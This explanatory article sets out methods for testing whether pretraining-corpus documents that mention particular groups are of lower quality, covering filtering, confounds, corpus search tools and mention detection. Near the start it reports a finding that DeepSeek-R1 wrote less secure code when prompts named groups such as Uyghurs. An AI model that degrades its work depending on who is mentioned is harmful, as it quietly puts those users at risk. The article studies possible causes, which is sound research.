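# Testing whether documents that mention particular groups are of lower quality in open pretraining corpora

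## What does it mean for documents that mention a group to be of lower quality?

Developers first train a language model on a pretraining corpus, a collection of billions or trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), where it learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Most companies keep their corpora private, but a few large ones are open for anyone to download or search, including The Pile, C4, Dolma and FineWeb. Researchers can check whether the documents in an open corpus that mention a given ethnicity, religion, gender, region or movement are of lower quality, on average, than its other documents.

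*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a report by the security company CrowdStrike, found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt named certain groups, including Uyghurs and Falun Gong. CrowdStrike could not establish the cause, but biased training data is one possibility, which is a reason to check the quality of documents that mention such groups.

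### From web page to training document

Most of the text in an open corpus comes from web pages collected by a crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds. The usual source is Common Crawl, an archive of more than 250 billion pages gathered since 2007. Software then extracts the readable text from each page and discards menus, advertisements and layout code. Errors at this step can lower a document's quality by leaving half a sentence or a stray menu in text that was well written. *ReGKG-2025* (2026), a paper on rebuilding a news database from archived pages, warns that extraction tools perform differently on different genres of page and get worse as websites change their structure.

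The later steps remove most of what remains. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes a corpus of about three trillion tokens and gives figures for its web portion. Keeping only pages that a language identifier scored as at least 50% likely to be English removed 61.7% of the web data by size. Deduplication removed roughly 70% of paragraphs, mainly headers and navigation text that recur across pages. Together, these two steps cut the data from 175.1 terabytes to 27.7. The next filters used rules about length, repetition and punctuation to catch badly formed text, and separate classifiers to catch hateful or sexual sentences.

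A document is one unit of the corpus, usually the text of a single web page or code file. Comparisons within a finished corpus cover only the documents that remain after filtering. For example, C4's makers dropped every page that contained a word from a list of obscene or otherwise "bad" words, which cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that this blocklist disproportionately removed text from and about minorities, including text that discusses LGBTQ+ identities. If the blocklist removes coarse forum threads about gay men but keeps news reports, the mentions left in C4 will look better than those on the web at large. They will look worse if it removes sex education pages but keeps spam.

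### Why the surrounding document could matter to a model

Any regularity that helps a model predict the next token lowers its pretraining loss. Suppose a group's name appears mostly in misspelt comment threads. A model that assigns a higher probability to misspellings after seeing the name will predict its training text better than one that does not. The training objective does not distinguish facts about the group from facts about the kind of page where people discuss it.

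Some evidence suggests that models pick up associations of this kind, though it concerns tone. Dodge and colleagues asked a question-answering model 294,000 questions, each forcing a choice between two ethnicities, and found that it leaned towards "Jewish" for favourable answers and against "Arab". In C4 paragraphs containing the word "Jewish", 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". This is a correlation across only two groups, and it doesn't show whether bad spelling or insecure code carries over from corpus to model in the same way.

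### Raw and adjusted differences

Let M record whether a document mentions the group (1 if it does, 0 if not), and let Q be some measure of the document's quality. The raw difference is

E[Q | M = 1] − E[Q | M = 0]

where E stands for an average and the bar means "among documents for which". In words: average quality where the group appears, minus average quality where it does not. When a high Q means a good document, a negative result means that the documents mentioning the group are worse. When Q counts errors or security flaws, the sign reads the other way.

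The definition does not specify which documents to compare against. Every other document in the corpus would include weather tables and shopping pages that mention no people. Documents that mention another group of the same kind, such as another ethnicity, are a closer match.

A raw difference can arise even if nobody writes worse about the group. Suppose that forum posts score 1 and encyclopedia articles score 3, whoever they mention. If 80% of the documents about the group are forum posts and 20% are encyclopedia articles, they average 1.4. If the comparison documents have the reverse proportions, they average 2.6. The raw difference is −1.2, and all of it comes from genre. Genre is a confound, a feature associated with both group mentions and quality that can therefore produce a difference in quality between documents that mention the group and the comparison documents.

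The adjusted difference is the same subtraction made among documents that are alike in stated features, such as source site, genre and language. One way to calculate it is to sort the documents into cells (English forum posts on one site, say), subtract within each cell, and average the results using weights fixed in advance. In the invented example the adjusted difference is zero. Real confounds can be as large as the one in that example. *propella-1* (2026), which describes a system for labelling documents on several properties, compared German-language collections. The system rated 21.4% of the documents in FinePDFs, a corpus drawn from PDF files, as excellent, against 2.4% in the web corpus FineWeb-2, a ninefold difference between sources within a single language. A group that people discuss mainly in reports and papers would therefore seem to have better documents than a group that they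 discuss mainly on web pages.

The raw difference in quality describes what a model is exposed to, since the model trains on the documents as they are. The adjusted difference comes closer to showing whether people write worse about this group than about comparable subjects. But adjustment can also remove differences that matter. If serious newspapers ignore a group and only content farms write about it, a comparison within each site won't show this, although it may be the most important fact about how the corpus covers the group.

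### Mention, author, dialect and audience

A document mentions a group if it contains an expression that refers to the group, regardless of who wrote the document, in what language, or for whom. For example, a British newspaper's report on Xinjiang may mention the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people of western China, even if its author and expected readers have no connection with them. A Uyghur engineer's post about databases may not mention the group, and neither may a recipe written in the Uyghur language. An English leaflet of legal advice for Uyghur asylum seekers mentions the group and is written for its members, but its author may not be Uyghur. A study of "Uyghur content" could reasonably include all four documents, and there is no reason to expect them to have the same quality.

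Research on documents written by a group is easy to misread as research on documents that mention it. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) scored articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers with a copy of the quality filter used for OpenAI's GPT-3 language model. Newspapers from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas tended to score higher. This finding is about where the writers live, so it does not show how the filter treats articles that mention poor or rural people.

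Dialect is an equally unreliable guide to authorship. In *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American Language, the variety of English that many African Americans use, to judge texts from C4. Of the texts in which the annotators recognised features of the variety, they thought 51% were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those (70%) did not look human-written to them, and the rest included posts by companies imitating the style. The annotators judged from the text alone, since nobody knew the real authors. But their judgements are reason enough not to treat a low score for dialect-like text as a low score for Black writers, still less for documents that mention Black people.

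Region labels are similarly ambiguous. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) point out that a label may refer to the author's location, the server's location, the intended audience or the country usually linked with a language. They labelled documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2 by their web addresses and checked samples of the labels against the server's location and the locale declared in the page's code. Among their most confident labels, all three signals agreed for 9.1% of addresses and all three disagreed for 14.4%. Web addresses also don't identify a document's subject, so a study that used them to find documents about Tibet would be measuring a different set of documents.

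### Quality, sentiment and toxicity

Quality, for the purpose of this comparison, can mean any of three measurements. A quality classifier is a model that scores a document by its predicted usefulness for training, or by its likeness to reference text that someone has chosen, often Wikipedia. An error count records faults in the writing, such as misspellings or broken grammar, usually per thousand words. A vulnerability scan applies to source code: a program searches each file for patterns known to cause security flaws. (A code file can mention a group too, in a comment, a variable name or a piece of text that the program displays.)

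Measurements of document quality can disagree. A product listing may be free of errors and still get a low classifier score, the transcript of an excellent lecture may be full of errors, and secure code may have badly spelt comments. A study that reports "lower quality" should therefore state which measurement it used, and a result on one measurement is weak evidence about the others.

Of the three measurements, the classifier score is the easiest to overinterpret. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), which applies ten classifiers to about three million pages, treats their scores as a proxy for later benchmark results and "not intrinsic document quality". Style alone can change the scores. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), rewriting documents in the style of Wikipedia raised the average score from one widely used classifier from 1.19 to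 1.49. Soldaini and colleagues object to the term "quality filter" because, they argue, such filters select text by criteria that are "inherently ideological". Deas and colleagues use "quality" to mean how faithfully a text portrays the language of native speakers, which is reasonable to care about but is not captured by any of the three measurements.

A document's sentiment is separate from its quality. A well-written article about a massacre, for example, is negative in sentiment but high in quality. The distinction matters most for groups with a history of persecution. Much of what people write about them concerns violence and discrimination, so a researcher who used sentiment to measure quality would rate documents about nearly every such group as worse, however well written they were.

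Toxicity, meaning hateful, abusive or sexually explicit language, is also separate from quality. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran quality filters and toxicity filters over the same English web text. A classifier trained to prefer Wikipedia-like documents removed 15% of the sentences but kept more than 90% of those that word lists and toxicity classifiers had flagged as harmful. Word lists and toxicity classifiers removed mentions of women at the highest rates, while the quality classifiers removed mentions of men at the highest rates. A "quality" measure that pooled the two kinds of filter could therefore rate documents that mention either women or men as worse, depending on the mix.

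### What existing studies hold constant

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured how document quality varies with group mentions while holding site, genre and language all constant, at least for web text. Several studies come close in different ways.

Stranisci and Hardmeier's experiment is the closest in subject because it combines mentions with quality classifiers. They looked for named people in five samples of about 100,000 web documents each and used Wikidata, a public database, to sort these people by gender and origin. All the text was in English, but site and genre varied, so a gap between men and women could easily come from the mix of sports pages, celebrity news and biographies in which their names appear. The experiment also covered only named people, so a page about "Nigerian women" that names nobody would not count.

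*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) widened the search to words for genders and nationalities, but its filters target toxicity and sexual content, and again there are no controls for site or genre. It also calculated each group's rate only among sentences that at least one filter had flagged. The rates therefore show which filters flag which groups within that set, but not how often an ordinary sentence about a group gets flagged.

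The school newspaper study by Gururangan and colleagues controls for genre because every text is an English-language student newspaper article. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) used the method closest to an adjusted difference. It took English-language websites with an "about" page, used that page to identify who ran the site and where, and scored one other page from the same site. It then used regressions, which estimate the effect of each feature while holding the others fixed, to predict the scores from topic, world region, page length and whether an individual or an organisation ran the site. For the quality classifiers, many topics had stronger effects than any of the other features. The language identifiers gave the lowest scores to sites from Asia even after the adjustment.

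But the region in that study is the website creator's, so its result concerns authors rather than the groups mentioned on the page. The study also scored only one page per site, so its data can't be used to compare pages from the same site. To estimate how scores differ within a site between pages that mention a group and pages that don't, a researcher would have to record whether each page mentions the group, instead of the creator's region, and sample many pages of both kinds from each site.

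## Which training corpora can be searched, and how do the search tools work?

To compare documents within one site, a researcher needs each document's URL. Quality scores included in the corpus save work. To find out what a filter did to documents about a group, the researcher also needs the documents it rejected. Few open corpora provide all three.

### What each corpus keeps

| Corpus | Size | Source | URLs | Quality scores | Rejected documents |
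|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 211 million documents | 22 collections of web pages, books, papers and code | No, only the collection's name | No | No |
| C4 | 365 million documents | Common Crawl, April 2019 | Yes | No | Yes, in two less filtered versions |
| Dolma 3 (pool) | 10 billion documents | Mostly Common Crawl, plus PDFs, code and papers | Varies by source | Quality bands for web pages | Some |
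| FineWeb | About 15 trillion tokens | Common Crawl | Yes | Only in the FineWeb-Edu subset | No |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.9 billion documents | Common Crawl | Yes | Yes, for the pages it kept | In a separate raw pool |
| RedPajama-v2 | Over 100 billion documents | 84 Common Crawl snapshots, five languages | Yes | Over 40 measures for about 30 billion documents | Mostly yes |
| The Stack | 545 million files | GitHub | No, but repository names | No | No |

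The counts for The Pile, C4 and The Stack come from *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), a study of ten corpora. Those for DCLM-Baseline come from *API Endpoint*, the documentation for the infini-gram search service, and FineWeb's size comes from *FineWeb*, a report by Hugging Face, the company that built it. Token totals are hard to compare because they depend on how software splits the text. The Pile has 286 billion tokens by Elazar and colleagues' count and 383 billion by infini-gram's. Document counts include duplicates, which make up more than 60% of the documents in The Pile, largely because its makers included some sources more than once. A low-quality page about a group could therefore enter an average several times.

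RedPajama-v2 looks like the best fit for web text. Its developer, the company Together, published measurements of each document and left most of the filtering to users, so the corpus still includes low-scoring pages. The public search tools instead cover its predecessor, RedPajama, which is a different and much smaller corpus.

TensorFlow's loader for an earlier release of Dolma provides an identifier, the text, the source and two dates, but no quality score. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes two forms of Dolma 3, a pool of 9.31 trillion tokens and the mix of 5.93 trillion on which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained its Olmo 3 models. In the pool, Ai2 sorts the Common Crawl pages into folders by 24 topics and 20 quality bands, so the folder's name can be used as a coarse quality score. A researcher could take one topic and check whether pages that mention a group are in lower quality bands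 than the rest. However, the pool isn't raw, because Ai2 had already removed duplicates and badly formed pages.

For code, The Stack is a better starting point than Dolma 3. The code in Dolma 3 comes from Stack-Edu, which a classifier had already filtered for educational value. Dolma 3's training mix also repeats files, so it has 526 million files, compared with 167 million in the pool.

### Inverted indexes

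Reading trillions of tokens from start to finish for every query would take far too long, so search tools build an index in advance. Take a corpus of three documents:

1. Tibetan music is old
2. Uyghur music is new
3. old Uyghur music

An inverted index works like the index of a book. It lists each word with the documents that contain it.

| Word | Documents |
|---|---|
| is | 1, 2 |
| music | 1, 2, 3 |
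| new | 2 |
| old | 1, 3 |
| Tibetan | 1 |
| Uyghur | 2, 3 |

Queries built from AND, OR and NOT are called Boolean. The software answers the query "Uyghur AND old" by fetching the lists for the two words and keeping the documents on both, which leaves document 3. For "Uyghur OR Tibetan", it merges the lists and returns all three documents. The query "music NOT Uyghur" returns document 1, and queries like this can find comparison documents that cover the same subject but don't name the group. To find the phrase "Uyghur music", the index must also record each word's position in a document, so that the software can check that "music" directly follows "Uyghur".

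Most such tools also normalise words before indexing them, for instance by ignoring capital letters, so that a search also matches variants of a word. *What's In My Big Data?* is both a paper and a toolkit. The toolkit's search component runs on Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine built on inverted indexes, and can count and retrieve the documents that match a query.

Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, used the same engine at a much larger scale. They indexed 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion training tokens for Apertus, a family of open Swiss language models, including most of its FineWeb-Edu text and a third of FineWeb-2. Their index supports inexact matching and Boolean queries. They published the code, but ran it on a national supercomputer. A smaller project, *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025), returns counts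 and highlighted snippets from FineWeb data.

*The ROOTS Search Tool* (Piktus, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool for searching ROOTS, the 1.6-terabyte corpus used to train the language model BLOOM, which covers 46 human and 13 programming languages. The tool uses an inverted index for approximate searches, ranked by relevance, and a suffix array for exact ones. When the developers searched for "Two Muslims", many passages from a web crawl called OSCAR mentioned violence or terrorism, while those from Wikipedia and academic papers were more varied. This is a good reason to examine sources separately, but reading search results doesn't yield an average.

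### Suffix arrays

The builders of an inverted index must decide in advance what counts as a word, whereas a suffix array can find any string of any length. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known suffix array for training corpora.

The software first joins all documents into one long text, with a separator (here #) between them:

Tibetan music is old # Uyghur music is new # old Uyghur music

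Counting separators, this text has 13 positions. A suffix is everything from one position to the end. The software sorts all the suffixes alphabetically and stores only the position where each begins. That sorted list of positions is the suffix array. Here it is without the two suffixes that begin with a separator, which come last:

| Rank | Starts at position | Suffix begins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | is new # … |
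| 2 | 3 | is old # … |
| 3 | 13 | music |
| 4 | 7 | music is new … |
| 5 | 2 | music is old … |
| 6 | 9 | new # … |
| 7 | 11 | old Uyghur music |
| 8 | 4 | old # … |
| 9 | 1 | Tibetan music … |
| 10 | 12 | Uyghur music |
| 11 | 6 | Uyghur music is new … |

All suffixes that begin with the same string are next to each other in the list. To count "Uyghur music", the software finds the first and last entries that begin with it, at ranks 10 and 11, so the count is two. It doesn't need to read any entries between the first and last. It finds each end by checking the middle of the list, discarding the half that can't contain it, and repeating with the other half. This takes about 40 steps in a list of a trillion entries, and infini-gram returns a count in under 20 milliseconds on average. To retrieve a document, the software goes to the stored position and reads outwards to the nearest separators.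 Position 12 is in document 3, and position 6 is in document 2.

The search counts every occurrence, so one document may be counted many times. A researcher who picks random ranks from the range of matches is 20 times as likely to draw a document that names the group 20 times as one that names it once. The sample will therefore lean towards long documents and those mainly about the group. Weighting each draw by one over the document's number of matches corrects for this.

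Suffix arrays take a lot of disk space. Infini-gram uses two bytes per token for the text and five for the array, and the download for the DCLM part of one corpus is 33 tebibytes, according to infini-gram's *Python Package*. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduced the index to 44% of the size of the text with an FM-index, a structure biologists use to search genomes. It keeps only every 32nd entry of the suffix array, plus a compressed record of what comes immediately before each suffix. In the table, the suffixes at ranks 3 to 5 all begin with "music", and the words before them are "Uyghur", "Uyghur" and "Tibetan", so "Uyghur music" must occur twice. The real index does this letter by letter. The smaller index is slower, and retrieving a document takes seconds.

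Exact matching can bias research on quality. A search for "Uyghur" misses every page that misspells the name, and those pages probably contain other errors too, so leaving them out would make the documents about the group look better than they are. Differences in capitalization and punctuation also cause missed matches. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), which counted phrases in The Pile and Dolma with infini-gram, searched for each phrase with and without an initial capital, and with straight and curly apostrophes, and added the counts.

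Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers (2026), in *InfiniSearch*, addressed the problem by asking a language model for related terms and searching for those as well. On a test collection with known answers, the search could then reach 85% of the relevant documents, up from 70%. The system ranks the results by relevance, which helps someone looking for evidence on a subject, but the top results are not a random sample of the documents about it.

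### What the services return

| Tool | Index | What it returns | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What's In My Big Data | Inverted | Counts and documents | No public service |
| ROOTS Search Tool | Both | Snippets of up to 128 words, some with URLs | No public service |
| infini-gram | Suffix array | Counts, and up to 10,000 tokens of a document | Public |
| infini-gram mini | FM-index | Counts, and up to 10,000 characters either side of a match | Public |
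| OLMoTrace | Suffix array | Snippets of 80 to 500 tokens, most with a URL | Public |
| Infini-News | FM-index | Whole articles with host, country, topic and language | Public |

Ruckdeschel and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the indexes behind What's In My Big Data and the ROOTS Search Tool had either gone offline or required users to host them. They describe infini-gram's index as the only public one for a corpus this large, but infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* documents another, which covers The Pile, DCLM-Baseline and seven monthly Common Crawl snapshots from 2025.

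infini-gram covers The Pile, C4, Dolma 1.7, the original RedPajama, DCLM-Baseline and the training data of several Olmo 2 models. Its limit of 10,000 tokens rarely matters, since the average document in DCLM-Baseline has about 1,500. The missing URL matters more, because without it a researcher can't compare documents from the same site. Queries with AND also need care. By default the terms must stand within 100 tokens of each other, and when a term has more than 50,000 matches the service examines only a random subset. The documentation warns that a query as simple as "birds AND oil" can therefore return zero, so a zero for a group's name and some other common word proves nothing.

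OLMoTrace takes a model's response and looks for the longest stretches that also appear word for word in the model's training data (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). It keeps the most distinctive ones and displays up to ten documents for each. This is useful for tracing a particular sentence but can't produce a representative sample of documents about a group. Most of what a model writes also has no long match. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traced more than 26,000 responses to moral dilemmas and found about 3% verbatim overlap.

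OLMoTrace would also be little help in finding where a model learned to write insecure code. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name interrupts the match. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source far lower than a competing method did.

*Infini-News* (2026) describes an index of 1.3 billion articles from Common Crawl's news archive. The index has the richest metadata, though it falls outside the usual pretraining corpora. Users can filter articles by host, publisher's country, topic and language, and read each one in full. Because every article is news, genre stays roughly constant, but results might not carry over to forums or shops.

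### Reading a random sample instead

A researcher can also do without an index. Publishers split large corpora into thousands of files, called shards, which a program can read over the internet one document at a time without storing them. The procedure is short:

1. Choose shards at random from the whole corpus. The first few may all come from one year or, in Dolma 3, from one topic and quality band.
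2. Check each document against a list of names for the group, including variant spellings.
3. Score every document, whether it mentions the group or not, and save the score with the URL and other metadata.

Streaming a corpus and matching its text directly gives the researcher the comparison documents, which an index search for the group's name does not return. The researcher also controls the matching and can work on corpora that nobody has indexed. *Who Put the I in AI?* used streaming and exact text matching to count phrases in two smaller datasets.

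Whether a random sample works better than an index depends mainly on how often pages mention the group. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* used 224 random files, about 0.25% of one Common Crawl snapshot, and got about three million usable pages. A sample of that size would contain about 3,000 pages on a group that one page in 1,000 mentions, which is plenty. It would contain only about three on a group that one page in a million mentions, so studying that group requires an index or a pass over the entire corpus.

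For rare groups, it makes sense to find mentions with an index and compare them with a random sample. Both must come from the same version of the corpus. The researcher should also cut documents to the same length before scoring them, because a difference in scores could otherwise come from comparing excerpts with whole pages.

### What a filtered corpus hides

Most of the corpora above have already been filtered for quality, which can erase the difference a researcher is looking for. Suppose a crawler finds 100,000 documents about each of two groups, and a classifier scores them from 0 to 5. The filter keeps documents that score 3 or more, which are 5% of those about group A and 15% of those about group B. In both groups, the documents that pass average 3.5 and the rest average 1. Before filtering, the average score is 1.125 for group A and 1.375 for group B, but after filtering it is 3.5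 for both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents before filtering | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Average score before filtering | 1.125 | 1.375 |
| Documents after filtering | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Average score after filtering | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Before filtering, documents about group A score 0.25 lower on average. After filtering, the difference is zero, because the average now depends only on how far the remaining documents exceed the threshold. If the few remaining documents about A were all excellent, A would even appear to have better documents.

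The equal averages are accurate for a model trained on the filtered corpus, since the text about A is on average as good as the text about B. But the corpus contains a third as much text about A. The filter has turned a difference in quality into a difference in quantity, which a study of average scores would miss. Error counts and vulnerability scans are less affected, because a filter hides differences in them only to the extent that they correlate with the score it used.

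Document quality should be measured before filtering, because published corpora usually lack the low-quality documents and the full range of scores. Malte Ostendorff's *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* scores raw crawl files for this reason. Infini-gram mini's seven Common Crawl snapshots also contain text that has not been quality-filtered, but comparing their counts with those in DCLM-Baseline does not isolate the effect of the quality filter. In the documentation's own examples, "University of Washington" occurs 893,632 times in the January 2025 snapshot (about 98 times per gigabyte of text) and 3,202,538 times in DCLM-Baseline (about 192 times per gigabyte). The whole increase can't be credited to the filter, because DCLM-Baseline is an English corpus, the snapshot includes every language, and the pages come from different years.

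C4 allows a cleaner comparison because its three public versions start from the same crawl. One has only the language filter, another adds the cleaning rules and deduplication, and the standard version adds the blocklist that Dodge and colleagues examined. A researcher can find the pages that mention a group in the least filtered version, look up their URLs in the other two, and calculate the share that remained after each step. Repeating this for a comparison group gives the two pass rates assumed in the invented example. C4's makers used rules rather than a quality classifier, but a researcher can still score the least filtered version with a current classifier and try different thresholds.

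## How do you tell whether a document mentions a group?

A pretraining corpus is too large for people to read, so a program has to identify which documents mention the group. Precision is the share of the program's matches that refer to the group, and recall is the share of mentions that it finds. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two and runs from 0 to 1.

Matching documents against a word list takes so little computing that it can be done over a whole corpus. Looking up people's names in a database takes more, and a trained classifier also needs hand-labelled examples.

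### Word lists and regular expressions

A regular expression is a search pattern that can match several forms of a word. Dodge and colleagues wrote 22 of these for identity terms when they studied C4's blocklist. The pattern `whites?` matches both "white" and "whites" because the question mark makes the "s" optional, but it also matches the "white" in "white wine" and "white paint".

Many researchers drop ambiguous words. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language model, leaves "straight", "white" and "black" out of its lists of the most common identity terms. *BeanCounter* (2024), which describes a corpus of business filings, drops the same three along with "bi", "pan", "ace" and "poly", because manual inspection showed that they usually meant something else. It keeps "Christian", although that is also a common first name. Dropping a word removes its false matches, but a study that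 drops "Black" can show little about Black people.

Another way to address the problem is to search for longer phrases. *The Pile* (2021) used phrases such as "black man" and "white woman". But people use these phrases in particular settings. The paper notes that news articles often describe suspects as, for example, an "asian man", and "unarmed" and "criminal" were among the words most strongly associated with the phrases for Black people. A quality comparison based on such phrases could therefore be comparing crime reports with other documents.

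One name can also contain another. Dodge and colleagues chose "Jewish" and "Arab" for their sentiment study partly because simple scripts could find them. The model they tested was slightly more negative about "African" than about "Arab", but a search for "African" also finds "African-American". Matching only whole words doesn't help, because most software treats a hyphen as the end of a word. The pattern has to exclude "African-American" explicitly. Dodge and colleagues' search required a space on both sides of the name, so it missed "Jewish" before a comma or full stop.

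For some groups, the main difficulty is spelling. English texts use "Uyghur", "Uighur" and "Uygur", and if official publications prefer one spelling and newspapers another, a search list with only one spelling favors some sources over others. Even a correctly spelled match may not refer to the people. "Uyghur" is also the name of a language and part of the name of the Xinjiang Uyghur Autonomous Region, so a company's postal address can produce a match. "Yellow Uyghur" refers to the Yugur, a different people.

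In *TIDE*, Klu and Sethi (2023) built a list of about 15,000 identity terms that includes common misspellings and flags terms with other meanings, such as "trans" but not "trans folks". They tested several ways of using the list on news-site comments that people had already labelled for mentions of identity groups. Matching whole words gave an F1 of 0.911, and a trained model did barely better, at 0.919. Rules for weeding out other meanings lowered the score because they also rejected real mentions. Whole-word matching would probably do worse on general web text, which has more shopping pages and fewer arguments about social groups.

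Klu and Sethi's rules kept a term if it described a person ("black woman") and rejected it if it described a thing ("black car"). A rule like this would also reject "Uyghur music". Whether that is an error depends on what the researcher wants to count. *Approaches to Analysing Historical Newspapers Using LLMs* (2026) separates references to a people, such as "Germans", from phrases like "German politics", which made up 126 of the 371 mentions in its test. A study of document quality could include both kinds of mention but should report them separately.

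Precision also varies between corpora, even for something as regular as an email address. Elazar and colleagues used the same pattern to search ten corpora for email addresses and checked 100 matches from each by hand. The pattern was right 99% of the time in C4 but only 43% of the time in The Pile.

### Linking names to a knowledge base

A document can be about a member of a group without naming the group. Named-entity recognition finds the names of people, places and organisations in a text, and entity linking matches each name to an entry in a database. Stranisci and Hardmeier used both to find the people in their web samples, in four steps:

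1. spaCy, a free language-processing library, marked every string that looked like a person's name.
2. The program searched Wikipedia for each name and discarded names that were too different from the page titles it found.
3. It retrieved the Wikidata identifier for each remaining page.
4. It kept only people in a dataset of 10.8 million that Stranisci and Hardmeier had built from Wikidata, with details such as country of birth, gender and ethnic minority.

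Each sample of about 103,000 documents yielded roughly 128,000 mentions. Two-thirds were of Western men, and only 4% were of women the researchers classed as "post-colonial".

The method misses anyone without a Wikipedia page, including most people who appear in local news, forums and court records. Wikipedia also covers Westerners and men more fully than other people. The method doesn't count references to a group as a whole. Stranisci and Hardmeier acknowledge these gaps and say they favoured precision over recall. The method also counts some documents that don't mention the group. For example, a match report that names a footballer born in Lagos would count towards Nigeria even if it never mentioned the country.

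Tools that recognise names in text can miss some groups' names more often than others'. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) points out that names such as May, Jordan and Brown are also ordinary words or places. In *Assessing Demographic Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (2020), one model recognised 96% of names typical of White women and 70% of those typical of Black women, although another model had almost no gap. *Behind the Mask* (2022) tested commercial tools on several sets of real names. Google's tool missed 56% of Black people's names and 29% of White people's in one set, but about 18% of both in another.

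Missed names matter most when they are concentrated in low-quality documents. Developers train many name recognisers on edited news, so these tools probably miss more names in a forum post without capital letters than in a newspaper article. The documents found to mention a group would then look better than the full set of documents that mention it.

### Trained classifiers

A relevance classifier reads a word in context and decides whether it refers to the group. In the largest recent example, *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)*, Hemmatian, Hadjarab and colleagues (2026) collected 527 million Reddit posts about race, sexuality, age, ability, body weight and skin tone. They started with long keyword lists, including slang and slurs, and removed posts that were not in English. They then trained a separate classifier for each of the six subjects on about 1,500 posts that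 two people had rated. Finally, they wrote patterns to remove errors that the classifiers kept making, such as "Walter White", a television character.

| Subject | F1 of the first classifier | Irrelevant posts after it | Irrelevant posts in the final check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight | .987 | 16.5% | 4.0% |
| Sexuality | .955 | 14.5% | 5.0% |
| Age | .886 | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Ability | .846 | 20.5% | 6.0% |
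| Race | .811 | 51.0% | 8.0% |
| Skin tone | .781 | 44.0% | 9.3% |

(The final check covers comments and counts a post as relevant only if both raters accepted it.)

Race was the hardest case. On a test set of 150 posts, the first classifier had a precision of 81%, but when raters checked 200 posts it had accepted, about half had nothing to do with race. Two rounds of patterns still left 31% and 41% of posts irrelevant in samples of 100. Only retraining the classifier on new examples and making it stricter brought the irrelevant share below 10%. On the original test set, the stricter version made no false matches but missed 24% of the relevant posts. Recall figures like this don't count relevant posts that used none of the keywords.

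The ISAAC classifiers are public, but a researcher who applied them to a pretraining corpus would have to check their accuracy again, since web pages differ from Reddit posts. They also identify only the subject of a post, such as race, so the researcher would need another step to separate posts about White people from posts about Black people.

Other work also gained precision but lost recall. *Augmenting Human-Centered Racial Covenant Detection and Georeferencing with Plug-and-Play NLP Pipelines* (2025) looked for clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races. A trained model raised document-level precision by 34% over approximate word matching but missed 11% of the relevant deeds that word matching had found. Most trained detectors also find only explicit mentions, according to *HebID* (2025), a paper on identity terms in Hebrew political posts.

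A large language model can do the same job from written instructions. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) used one to find the names of AI products in Reddit posts and reached F1 scores between 0.956 and 1 on 397 posts checked by hand. Product names are probably easier to identify than mentions of a group that use a word like "black". Running such a model on billions of documents would also be expensive, so it makes more sense to run it only on documents that a word list has already picked out.

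### What false matches do to the result

Suppose documents about a group score 10 points lower than the comparison documents on a 100-point scale. A word list finds them with 60% precision, and its false matches have the same average score as the comparison documents. The measured difference is then 0.6 × 10, or 6 points. Dividing this by the precision gives the true difference.

That correction fails when the false matches have a quality of their own. In general,

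measured difference = p × d + (1 − p) × f

where p is the precision, d is the true difference, and f is the difference between the false matches and the comparison documents. If the list includes "black", many false matches may be "Black Friday" advertisements. With p = 0.6 and d = −10, the possibilities include:

| False matches | f | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|
| Like the comparison documents | 0 | −6 |
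| Advertisements that score 30 points lower | −30 | −18 |
| Edited articles about chess that score 20 points higher | +20 | +2 |

The advertisements triple the apparent gap, and the chess articles reverse it. If there were no true difference, the advertisements alone would still produce a gap of 12 points.

TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, explain that classification errors can exaggerate a result as well as weaken it, which many researchers don't expect. In a simple comparison of two variables, random errors only weaken the result. Once a regression includes other variables, even random errors can exaggerate a result, and systematic errors can push it in any direction. Of the 48 studies reviewed in the paper, 85% reported measures such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results for the errors.

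Correcting for false matches requires people to check a random sample of the matches. With 300 checked matches and a precision of 60%, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points. If the false matches resemble the comparison documents, a measured gap of 6 points then corresponds to a true gap of between 9 and 11. The researcher can test that assumption with the same sample by scoring the false matches separately and estimating f. TeBlunthuis and colleagues also propose a statistical method that combines a small hand-checked sample with the full set of automatic labels. In their simulations, it handled both random and systematic errors. An older method, multiple imputation, did too when the automatic label was an explanatory variable, as a group mention is here, but only their method handled systematic errors in the outcome.

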